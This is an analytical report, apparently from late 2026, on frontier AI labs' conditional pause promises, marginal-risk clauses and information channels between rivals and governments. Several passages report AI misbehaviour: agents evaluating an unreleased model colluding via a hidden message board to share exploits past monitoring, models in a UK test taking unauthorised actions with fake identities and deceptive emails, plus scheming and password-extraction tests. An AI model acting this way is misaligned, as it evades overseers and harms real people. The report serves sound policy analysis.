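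Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, but admits that this has been hard to define. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. In April, the company specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the phrase to mean researchers' output. In July, it ruled out cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have dropped to a 3-fold gain a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate, since two years at 3-fold also give 9, but overall progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Three definitions in less than five months suggest honest effort, but rivals hoping to rely on a promise would want a more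 stable trigger.

### Whether an outsider could tell

The promise Anthropic makes as leader requires it to find out whether its competitors have reached this threshold. An outsider might be able to pay for access to a company's newest public model and compare it with earlier ones. Over several releases, this could show that capabilities were rising faster, but not why. A company that increased its computing power 27-fold and its algorithmic efficiency 3-fold would get the same 81-fold gain as one that increased its computing power 3-fold and its efficiency 27-fold, but only the second would look like a case of automated research. To distinguish them, an outsider would need to know how much computing power went into each model, what the researchers did and how much of their work AI performed.

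Even Anthropic can struggle to tell when its own progress has accelerated significantly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording of one risk warning through Anthropic's filings for its stock market flotation. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this judgement on its overall progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current models.

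In a technical document dated a day before that announcement, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But a competitor could have tested Mythos 5.2 as thoroughly as possible and still learned little about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because the deciding evidence was in forecasts of later models. The filing does not specify which models those are, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

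Even METR, which had far better access than any competitor would get, could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's August report on its risks put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the figures in the private version that it was 1.97, which is below the threshold by a margin too small to measure. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. Anthropic is unlikely to do better when it judges several rivals from outside.

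Anthropic may not need such precise evidence, however. To know that it has a significant lead, it only needs to know that its rivals are far from automating AI research. A company with little computing power and public models two years out of date is probably not close to doing so. Such evidence is much less useful for judging well-funded rivals such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which may keep their best models private. Those are presumably the companies that matter most to Anthropic's decision.

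The November announcement made this a practical matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its IPO. Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to take its own measures, such as the logging and security research, but does not by itself require a delay. A delay would be required only if Anthropic had a highly capable model, or was about to develop one, and also had the required evidence about its competitors. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

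### The dispute over the old promise

Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was giving up a policy that seemed to bind it in advance. A LessWrong commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy this way on more than a dozen occasions, and that they had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. If the promise had depended on other developers all along, the commenter argued, Anthropic could have said so in the policy.

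Defenders of the change reply that the promise was never as firm as people thought. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He also notes that METR's original proposal for such policies suggested flexibility in case careless companies rushed ahead. In an earlier report on such commitments, Karnofsky had suggested a clause letting a company stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models. He says the policies were supposed to push companies to improve their safeguards and to test rules that governments might later adopt, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

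The critics read the old promise more accurately. Anthropic writes in the new policy that the previous one committed it to reducing risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A warning that the company might change a promise later does not make the promise conditional today. Karnofsky is right, though, that nobody should have mistaken it for a contract. Another LessWrong comment makes the same point more harshly, arguing that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes.

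The two versions of the policy differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, if Anthropic lacked safeguards in that situation, it had to pause unless it openly changed its rules. METR's proposal would have required a company using the exception to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic can continue without invoking an exception, because its promise to pause doesn't take effect while its rivals' progress is unknown.

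Karnofsky's best argument for the change is that a promise nobody intends to keep can distort a company's judgement. He writes that the demands people read into the old policy were damaging Anthropic's risk assessment, presumably because staff knew that an honest finding of danger could force an enormous pause they considered pointless. He also doubts that there is a clear point at which models become dangerous. Anthropic added stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The policy had worked well for a less drastic goal, making models harder to trick into helping with weapons. It led many parts of the company to cooperate on that work, which he thinks would not otherwise have happened.

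But some of the same objections apply to the new promises. They depend on a line that Anthropic finds hard to define, and Anthropic would still have to delay if it found that it had crossed the line with a clear lead. Staff who do not want a delay can now doubt either that their own models have crossed the line or that competitors are clearly behind, and it is fairly easy to have doubts about competitors.

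Other critics worried about the effect on the industry. One LessWrong commenter thought that even one company committed to showing that its risks are low was better than none, because without one, releasing models without such proof becomes normal. Another argued that a "cautious" company that speeds up to match an incautious one is no longer cautious. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic's collective-action argument, which depends on the company using its position at the frontier to make AI safer. Anthropic may do so, but it would have to show this through its actions.

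Some readers welcomed the change. One wrote that unilateral commitments had turned out to be a bad approach and that the new approach was a great one. Critics had quoted another participant's earlier defence of the old policy. That participant said its value had always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. Such regulation now looked very unlikely, so Anthropic was relying on transparency instead.

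Anthropic's business plans add to the doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that it will admit outside evaluators regardless of what others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In his reading, automated AI research is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A company that believes this will not easily conclude that it has a comfortable lead.

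Anthropic may make a more general promise. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research itself, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

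## Clauses that let a developer relax when a rival does

Anthropic owes no delay under Appendix A when it cannot tell how far behind its rivals are. Under a clause in OpenAI's safety policy, not knowing what a rival has done should have the opposite effect. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival has built something dangerous with weaker ones, but only after OpenAI confirms that this has happened. If OpenAI cannot see enough of the rival's work to confirm it, its usual requirements stay in force.

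A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has already relaxed its own. The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company adds little risk by offering the same help. But the second company may be wrong about what the first company's model offers, and the first may have a similar clause, so each could relax in response to the other.

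### What OpenAI would have to confirm

OpenAI's clause is section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons. It has "Critical" capability if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. By default, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model.

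The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to validate that claim.

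OpenAI did not explain what rigorous confirmation involves, and no outsider has to agree that the confirmation was rigorous enough. Under the framework's general procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Confirmation would be easiest for a released model with almost no safeguards. Suppose OpenAI asks a rival's public model to break into a well-defended test system. If the model succeeds, OpenAI learns that it is dangerous and that its refusals are weak. If the model refuses, OpenAI learns little about what it could do, which is one reason OpenAI tests its own models in versions that hardly ever refuse. Even a successful break-in leaves some doubt about the safeguards, because the rival might detect the misuse and ban the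 account an hour later, or offer such abilities only to vetted customers. OpenAI counts both practices as safeguards when it assesses its own models.

An unreleased system is much harder to judge because OpenAI cannot test it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the clause itself also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released. Judging a rival is hardest for AI self-improvement. One sign of Critical capability in that area is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. To confirm that about a rival's model, OpenAI would need something close to the rival's research records.

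Sometimes a developer supplies the evidence itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. But the same announcement described Astra's safeguards, and a company that volunteers such a warning is probably not the careless rival the clause is meant for. Former employees might expose a careless developer, but a rumour from them would not be rigorous confirmation.

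Outside assessors are more promising. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR, that would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside. An assessor with similar access to two companies could report whose safeguards were stronger without revealing how either company's worked. But a company with poor safeguards has little reason to let the assessor in. For now, OpenAI could probably confirm only the most blatant cases, and almost all of those would involve released models.

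OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting the three conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models, including "any public evidence" of how those companies protect them. If the group thought a danger was already widespread, it could accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without invoking section 4.3. Outsiders might find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

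Public evidence also tends to make rivals look less careful than they are, because it leaves out the safeguards they keep private. Sometimes there is hardly any evidence. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the same week as the update, saying it was not a frontier model. A competitor reviewing GPT-4.1 the way OpenAI reviews its competitors would have had little evidence to use.

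### Whether the clause is still in force

In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying it "will evolve" the document to cover safeguards across training and deployment. It gave no date and did not mention the marginal-risk clause. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 clause presumably still applies.

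The delay is awkward because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Instead, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model on 1 September, using the 2025 thresholds.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is weak evidence of restraint. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then cleared the model under its ordinary test, which requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It did not appeal to any rival's weaker protections, although it had a reason to save computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it was monitoring. The evidence is weak because it isn't clear that any rival's conduct would have met the trigger.

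Legal obligations may also limit the clause's effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, and it contains no marginal-risk clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI relaxed its voluntary standards, it would presumably still have to meet this requirement. But OpenAI judges what is acceptable, and its assessments may draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models, so rivals' conduct could still influence the result.

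### Other developers and the European code

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has reserved some freedom to relax if rivals do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, because Google DeepMind did not say it would first confirm what the others were doing or stay more protective than they were.

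Meta's framework of February 2025 instead built the comparison with rivals into its risk thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Meta would then have no safeguard to relax, because its model would not have crossed the threshold that required one.

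Anthropic's policy also had a marginal-risk clause before its 2026 rewrite. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Confirming that a rival is about to pass a threshold is even harder than confirming that it already has.

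The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also lets a company compare its model with another. OpenAI reviews every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs updating, and it may skip an update if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. The code reportedly requires a company to have sufficient visibility into the model it uses for comparison. A company can easily meet that requirement for its own earlier models, but seldom for a rival's. If it lacks that visibility, the stricter requirement stays in place, as it does under OpenAI's clause. The comparison is also safer than the one in a marginal-risk clause, because the company has to show that its model is no worse than one already judged acceptable, instead of comparing itself with a rival it considers careless.

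### How two careful developers could undo each other's safeguards

Suppose developers A and B both start with safeguards at level 10 on an agreed scale. Each is willing to relax but wants to stay 1 point stricter than it believes the other is. Each underestimates the other's level by 3 points, perhaps because it sees only published safeguards. They take turns adjusting.

| Who moves | Rival's true level | Rival's level as the mover sees it | Mover's new level |
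|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| A | 6 | 3 | 4 |

After three moves, A is at 4 and B is at 6, and two more moves would take them to 2 and then 0. Each time a developer moves, it wrongly believes it is the stricter of the two. Neither has lied or tried to gain an advantage.

Each move puts the mover 2 points below its rival's true level, because it underestimates the rival by 3 points and adds a margin of only 1. The spiral continues as long as the error is larger than the margin. If both developers underestimated by only 1 point, A would see B at 9, aim for 10 and stay where it was. Rigorous confirmation therefore has to be accurate enough for the margin a developer wants to keep, and one that intends to be only slightly safer than its rival needs very good information.

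Safeguard levels can fall even if the developers' estimates are right on average, because overestimates do not reverse the drops that underestimates cause. If A overestimates B's level as 13, a marginal-risk clause does not require A to respond, so A stays at 10. If A underestimates B's level by the same amount, A drops to 8.

A developer needs to find only one rival careless to invoke the clause, so having more rivals makes a mistake more likely. If it reviews five careful rivals independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly finding each one careless, the chance of at least one wrong finding is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

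OpenAI's requirements could interrupt the spiral, but they rely on different information.

| OpenAI's requirement | Effect on the spiral | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards | Prevents the first move if the error is no more than 1 point | The rival's actual safeguards, including unpublished ones |
| Do not meaningfully increase overall risk | Stops it if the developer allows for its rival's response and adds up all the changes since level 10 | Rivals' capabilities, safeguards and likely reactions |
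| Publicly acknowledge the change | Does not stop it, but reveals that it has begun | Nothing about the rival |
| Stay more protective and share information to validate this | Stops it if the rival can check the comparison and correct it | Both developers' safeguards |

The limit on overall risk is weaker if a developer considers each change separately. A drop of 2 points might seem tolerable each time, but five such drops would use up all 10 points. Measuring each change from the original level would prevent this, but OpenAI did not specify a starting point.

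When A publicly announces that it has relaxed because of B, B may protest that its safeguards are at 10, not 7. But B may also take the announcement as confirmation that A has become less careful, and relax under its own clause.

In the example, both developers already try to stay more protective, but this doesn't help because each misjudges how protective the other is. The duty to share information is much more useful. If A has to publish its evidence that B is at 7, then B, which knows its own safeguards best, can show that the evidence is incomplete. Doing so may require B to disclose security measures that it would rather hide from hackers, so a confidential assessor might be a better audience than the public. OpenAI did not say who it would share the information with.

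Accurate information would end the spiral, but it would not always keep safeguards high. If B really is at 2, A can confirm this and drop from 10 to 3 while remaining stricter than B. Only the limit on overall risk would then stop A. Accurate information about a careless rival can therefore make things worse, since A would have stayed at 10 if it could not confirm B's level.

### Whether a rival's weak safeguards justify weaker ones

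Critics attacked the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. On this view, writing such a clause shows that a company's safeguards are negotiable, and its rivals may relax theirs in anticipation.

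OpenAI argues that a rival's careless release could significantly increase the risk in the world and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If terrorists can get the same help elsewhere, strict refusals in ChatGPT may stop few of them while still obstructing legitimate biologists. OpenAI can also point out that it would have to announce any change and remain safer than the rival, and that it included the second requirement explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom. A company without a written clause could relax its safeguards without announcing it or meeting any conditions.

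The critics are right that the conditions depend heavily on OpenAI's judgement, but Marcus goes too far in treating the clause as proof that safety doesn't govern the company's decisions. A company that wanted only an excuse would hardly have promised to publicise any use of the clause.

OpenAI's argument works best for misuse, because an attacker who can use one unguarded model may not need another. It works badly for models that act harmfully on their own. Suppose each of two companies has a 1% chance a year of losing control of its AI, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1.99%, almost twice one company's risk, so the second company's safeguards matter about as much as they would if the first did not exist. OpenAI requires safeguards against both misuse and misaligned models, and it did not restrict the clause to misuse. If a rival stopped monitoring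 its AI agents, only an honest assessment of overall risk would prevent OpenAI from using that as a reason to monitor its own agents less.

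## What developers can already see of one another

If a frontier developer stopped monitoring its AI agents, its rivals might not find out for months. Since 2023, companies and governments have opened several channels for information about frontier models, but they designed these channels to manage safety and security risks. A developer that wants to know whether a rival has met some condition for slowing down has to rely on them anyway. It can learn a fair amount about the rival's released models, but the better evidence about unreleased ones mostly goes to governments.

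### What companies publish

A system card describes a new model's abilities, how its developer tested it and what safeguards the developer added. Companies used to publish these voluntarily, so OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 without one. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required developers to publish a report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law counts any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them.

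Rivals can read such a report on the day of release and check some of it against the model. But under SB 53 a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so the developer can use a model in its own research indefinitely without publishing a report on it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more than a single launch. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in late October 2025, assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. It estimated a very low but not negligible risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR published an independent review of the report.

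The later reports also discuss how far AI is automating Anthropic's research, which makes them the closest thing to a regular public account of how much AI is speeding up a developer's own work. But rivals see only the public version, and METR needed the private one to work out how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

### What companies tell each other

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deal that all the members signed in March 2025. The deal lets them tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get round a model's refusals, threats such as hackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Those capabilities include model autonomy, so a member could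 in principle warn the others that its newest model could run long projects by itself.

The information members have actually exchanged seems more practical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from early 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. These help a company defend its models but give little indication of how advanced anyone's next model is.

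Members may also use what they learn only for certain safety or security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). One is to inform a company's internal safety policies, which might allow a developer to act on a rival's warning when deciding whether its own policy required a delay. This is hard to confirm because the full agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

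The larger problem is that sharing is voluntary. A warning from a member is informative, but a member that stays silent may still have something to report. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and the Forum cannot provide that evidence because a close competitor could keep quiet. Companies outside the Forum, such as xAI, are not part of the exchange, although the Forum plans to try sharing with non-members.

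OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through the public interface that customers use, though both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

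In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. The two Claude models and o3 resisted every time. In another example, Opus 4 recognised an attack, reasoned that it should return nothing, and then printed the password while explaining why.

| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
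|---|---|
| Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts, without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Scheming, such as deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

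Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found signs of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and of cooperation with misuse. OpenAI said both problems were already among its research priorities.

OpenAI warned against treating the exercise as an exact comparison. Its testers had found some of the hostile prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so those prompts could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. The results were also soon out of date, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published them on 27 August.

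Cross-testing of this kind could still help trigger Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, for example if it showed that the competitor's models resisted jailbreaks much better. It could not trigger either promise that requires a delay, because the tests did not cover unreleased models or each company's internal safeguards.

### What companies must report to governments

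SB 53 does cover internal use, but the information goes to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests.

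Even if a rival could read the summaries, it might not learn from them how fast the developer was progressing. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human supervision, or evading control. A company whose AI had doubled the pace of its research could mention this if it thought the change made such an incident more likely, but SB 53 doesn't require it to report the pace.

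Developers must also report critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The category is narrow. A model that escapes control counts if it causes death or injury, or if it deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual report on these incidents without naming the companies.

New York has copied much of this. Starting in January 2027, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to send similar summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and to report incidents within 72 hours. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for sharing only incident reports and employees' disclosures. The New York office can also add reporting or publication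 requirements (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it could conceivably ask for figures on research speed later.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking on developers. Developers there will send regular summaries about internal use to the state's emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

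The audits could help hold developers to a conditional pause, though legislators may not have intended this. All three states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and California and New York can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer wrote a conditional pause into its framework, a state could enforce the promise, and an Illinois auditor might check it. But the fines are small for the industry, at up to $1 million for a violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. A developer could also amend its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

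Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice report to the European Commission's AI Office on the safety of their most capable models. OpenAI's framework for these rules covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, among other risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare several companies' safeguards, while competitors must rely on the published versions of the reports. Reporting is tied to putting a model on the European market, so the reports may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

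### What governments learn by testing models

When officials can test the models themselves, they don't have to rely on companies' summaries. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, now under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

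By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so it can measure abilities that rivals can't observe in the public version, which refuses the relevant requests. CAISI is therefore unusually well placed to know which American company has the most capable model. But its agreements are meant to inform the government, and rivals have no right to the results. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how quickly its developer is building the next one.

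A second American arrangement is more secretive. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the order classified the threshold for covered models and that developers would learn it only "as appropriate". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology.

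The secrecy also makes conditional slowdowns harder to arrange. If the threshold were public and the government announced which models crossed it, a developer could promise to slow down once a rival's model crossed it. It can't sensibly make that promise while the threshold is classified. The framework might also miss the models that matter most. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves out early versions and perhaps any model a company never means to sell.

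Developers can sometimes infer officials' views of a rival's models from their actions. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. Competitors could conclude that officials considered the models dangerous, though they would not have seen the evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute has shown that one government tester can examine two rivals' models at once. In July 2026, it gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with some safeguards turned off and access to the internet. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. OpenAI wrote that two of the 19 involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed the rest to an unnamed lab. According to the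 institute's account, as relayed by Nolan, the other 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Because the institute chose to publish its findings, each company learned how its rival's model had behaved, as did the public.

### What rivals pick up informally

The simplest informal way to gauge a rival's progress is to use its product. A developer can run its own tests on a competitor's newest public model within hours of release and repeat them with each update. It can't do this entirely freely, because the same access can be used to copy a model. In "distillation", a developer trains one model on another's answers, and *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) warns that this transfers the abilities without the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet agreed in April 2026 to share information about Chinese-linked distillation attempts, according to FDD (2026). Companies watching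 for distillation may well treat a rival's heavy automated testing as suspicious.

People who leave an AI developer know things about it that outsiders can't learn by testing its products. In August, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments with AI. Researchers this senior presumably know what their former employer's unreleased models can do. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law usually forbid them from passing on the details, but they still know whether their old laboratory seemed to be ahead. This knowledge goes out of date, and it does so sooner if AI is speeding up the laboratory's research.

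Accidents and leaks can reveal even more. At a conference in August, OpenAI's security researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. Rivals learned about the unreleased model, how OpenAI was using it and what its monitoring had apparently failed to stop, but only about three months later and only because something had gone wrong. California gives some legal protection to employees who notice a danger earlier, but it covers disclosures to the authorities or to certain people within the company, not to a competitor.

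Securities filings are a more orderly source, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its material risks and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic disclosed in such a filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, which is more than most channels reveal about internal acceleration. But companies that haven't sold shares to the public don't have to file anything comparable.

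Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power a developer has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes such estimates, and Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reproduces its chart of the computing power used to train leading models from 2020 to 2025. Chip makers' sales give a rough idea of how many chips exist and who bought them. Satellite images show new data centres, and the size of their cooling and power equipment suggests how many chips they can hold.

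Suppose satellite images suggest that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold for a frontier model. But the building would look the same from above whether the chips spent those days training one large model, running thousands of small experiments or answering customers' questions. Satellite images could therefore expose a developer that broke a promise to build no new data centres, but they would be nearly useless for checking a promise to stop a training run.

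An estimate of a rival's computing power can also help to detect internal acceleration, by showing how much of its progress came from better algorithms, though not whether AI improved them. The estimate would have to be fairly accurate. In the 81-fold yearly gain that would count as double the normal pace, for example, 27-fold would come from algorithms. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the algorithmic gain might be anywhere from 9-fold to 81-fold.

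### What governments know and rivals do not

| Channel | Who learns, and when | Capabilities | Safeguards | Compliance with a slowdown | Internal acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Everyone, at release | Released models | As the developer describes them | No | Little |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Everyone, periodically; reviewers see more | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members, when one chooses to share | Dangerous ones only | Mainly weaknesses | No | No |
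| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing | Both companies, then everyone; a pilot in 2025 | Few | Released models' behaviour | No | No |
| CAISI and UK testing | Governments, model by model | Yes, including some unreleased models | Partly | No | No |
| Unpublished US framework | US officials, up to 30 days before release | Models near release | Unclear | No | No |
| State internal-use summaries | State agencies, about every three months | Partly, including unreleased models | Partly | No | Only if the developer links it to catastrophic risk |
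| Illinois audits | Auditors, yearly from 2028 | No | Whether the developer complies with the law | Perhaps, if the promise is in its framework | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, mainly around release | Marketed models | Yes | No | Little |
| Use of rivals' products | Anyone, at any time | Released models | Refusals | No | No |
| Departing staff and leaks | Whoever hears, unpredictably | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
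| Securities filings | Everyone, at set intervals | Little | Little | No | Sometimes, in general terms |
| Estimates of computing power | Everyone, irregularly | A rough upper limit | No | New data centres only | Indirectly |

Governments know more than rivals about unreleased models, but no single government body has all the information. CAISI may know what a model can do, while an office in California knows how its developer assesses the risk of using it internally. The AI Office in Brussels has reports on models for the European market. None of them is responsible for telling Anthropic that its competitors are two years behind, or OpenAI that a rival has dropped its safeguards, and California's limits on access would seem to prohibit such disclosures.

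Compliance has the least public evidence because so few developers have promised a slowdown that anyone could check. Internal acceleration is nearly as hard to see. The most direct public evidence of it comes from Anthropic's voluntary disclosures, including figures on AI-led research, and from METR's reviews. A rival that published nothing similar could be moving just as fast.

### Why some of this should stay secret

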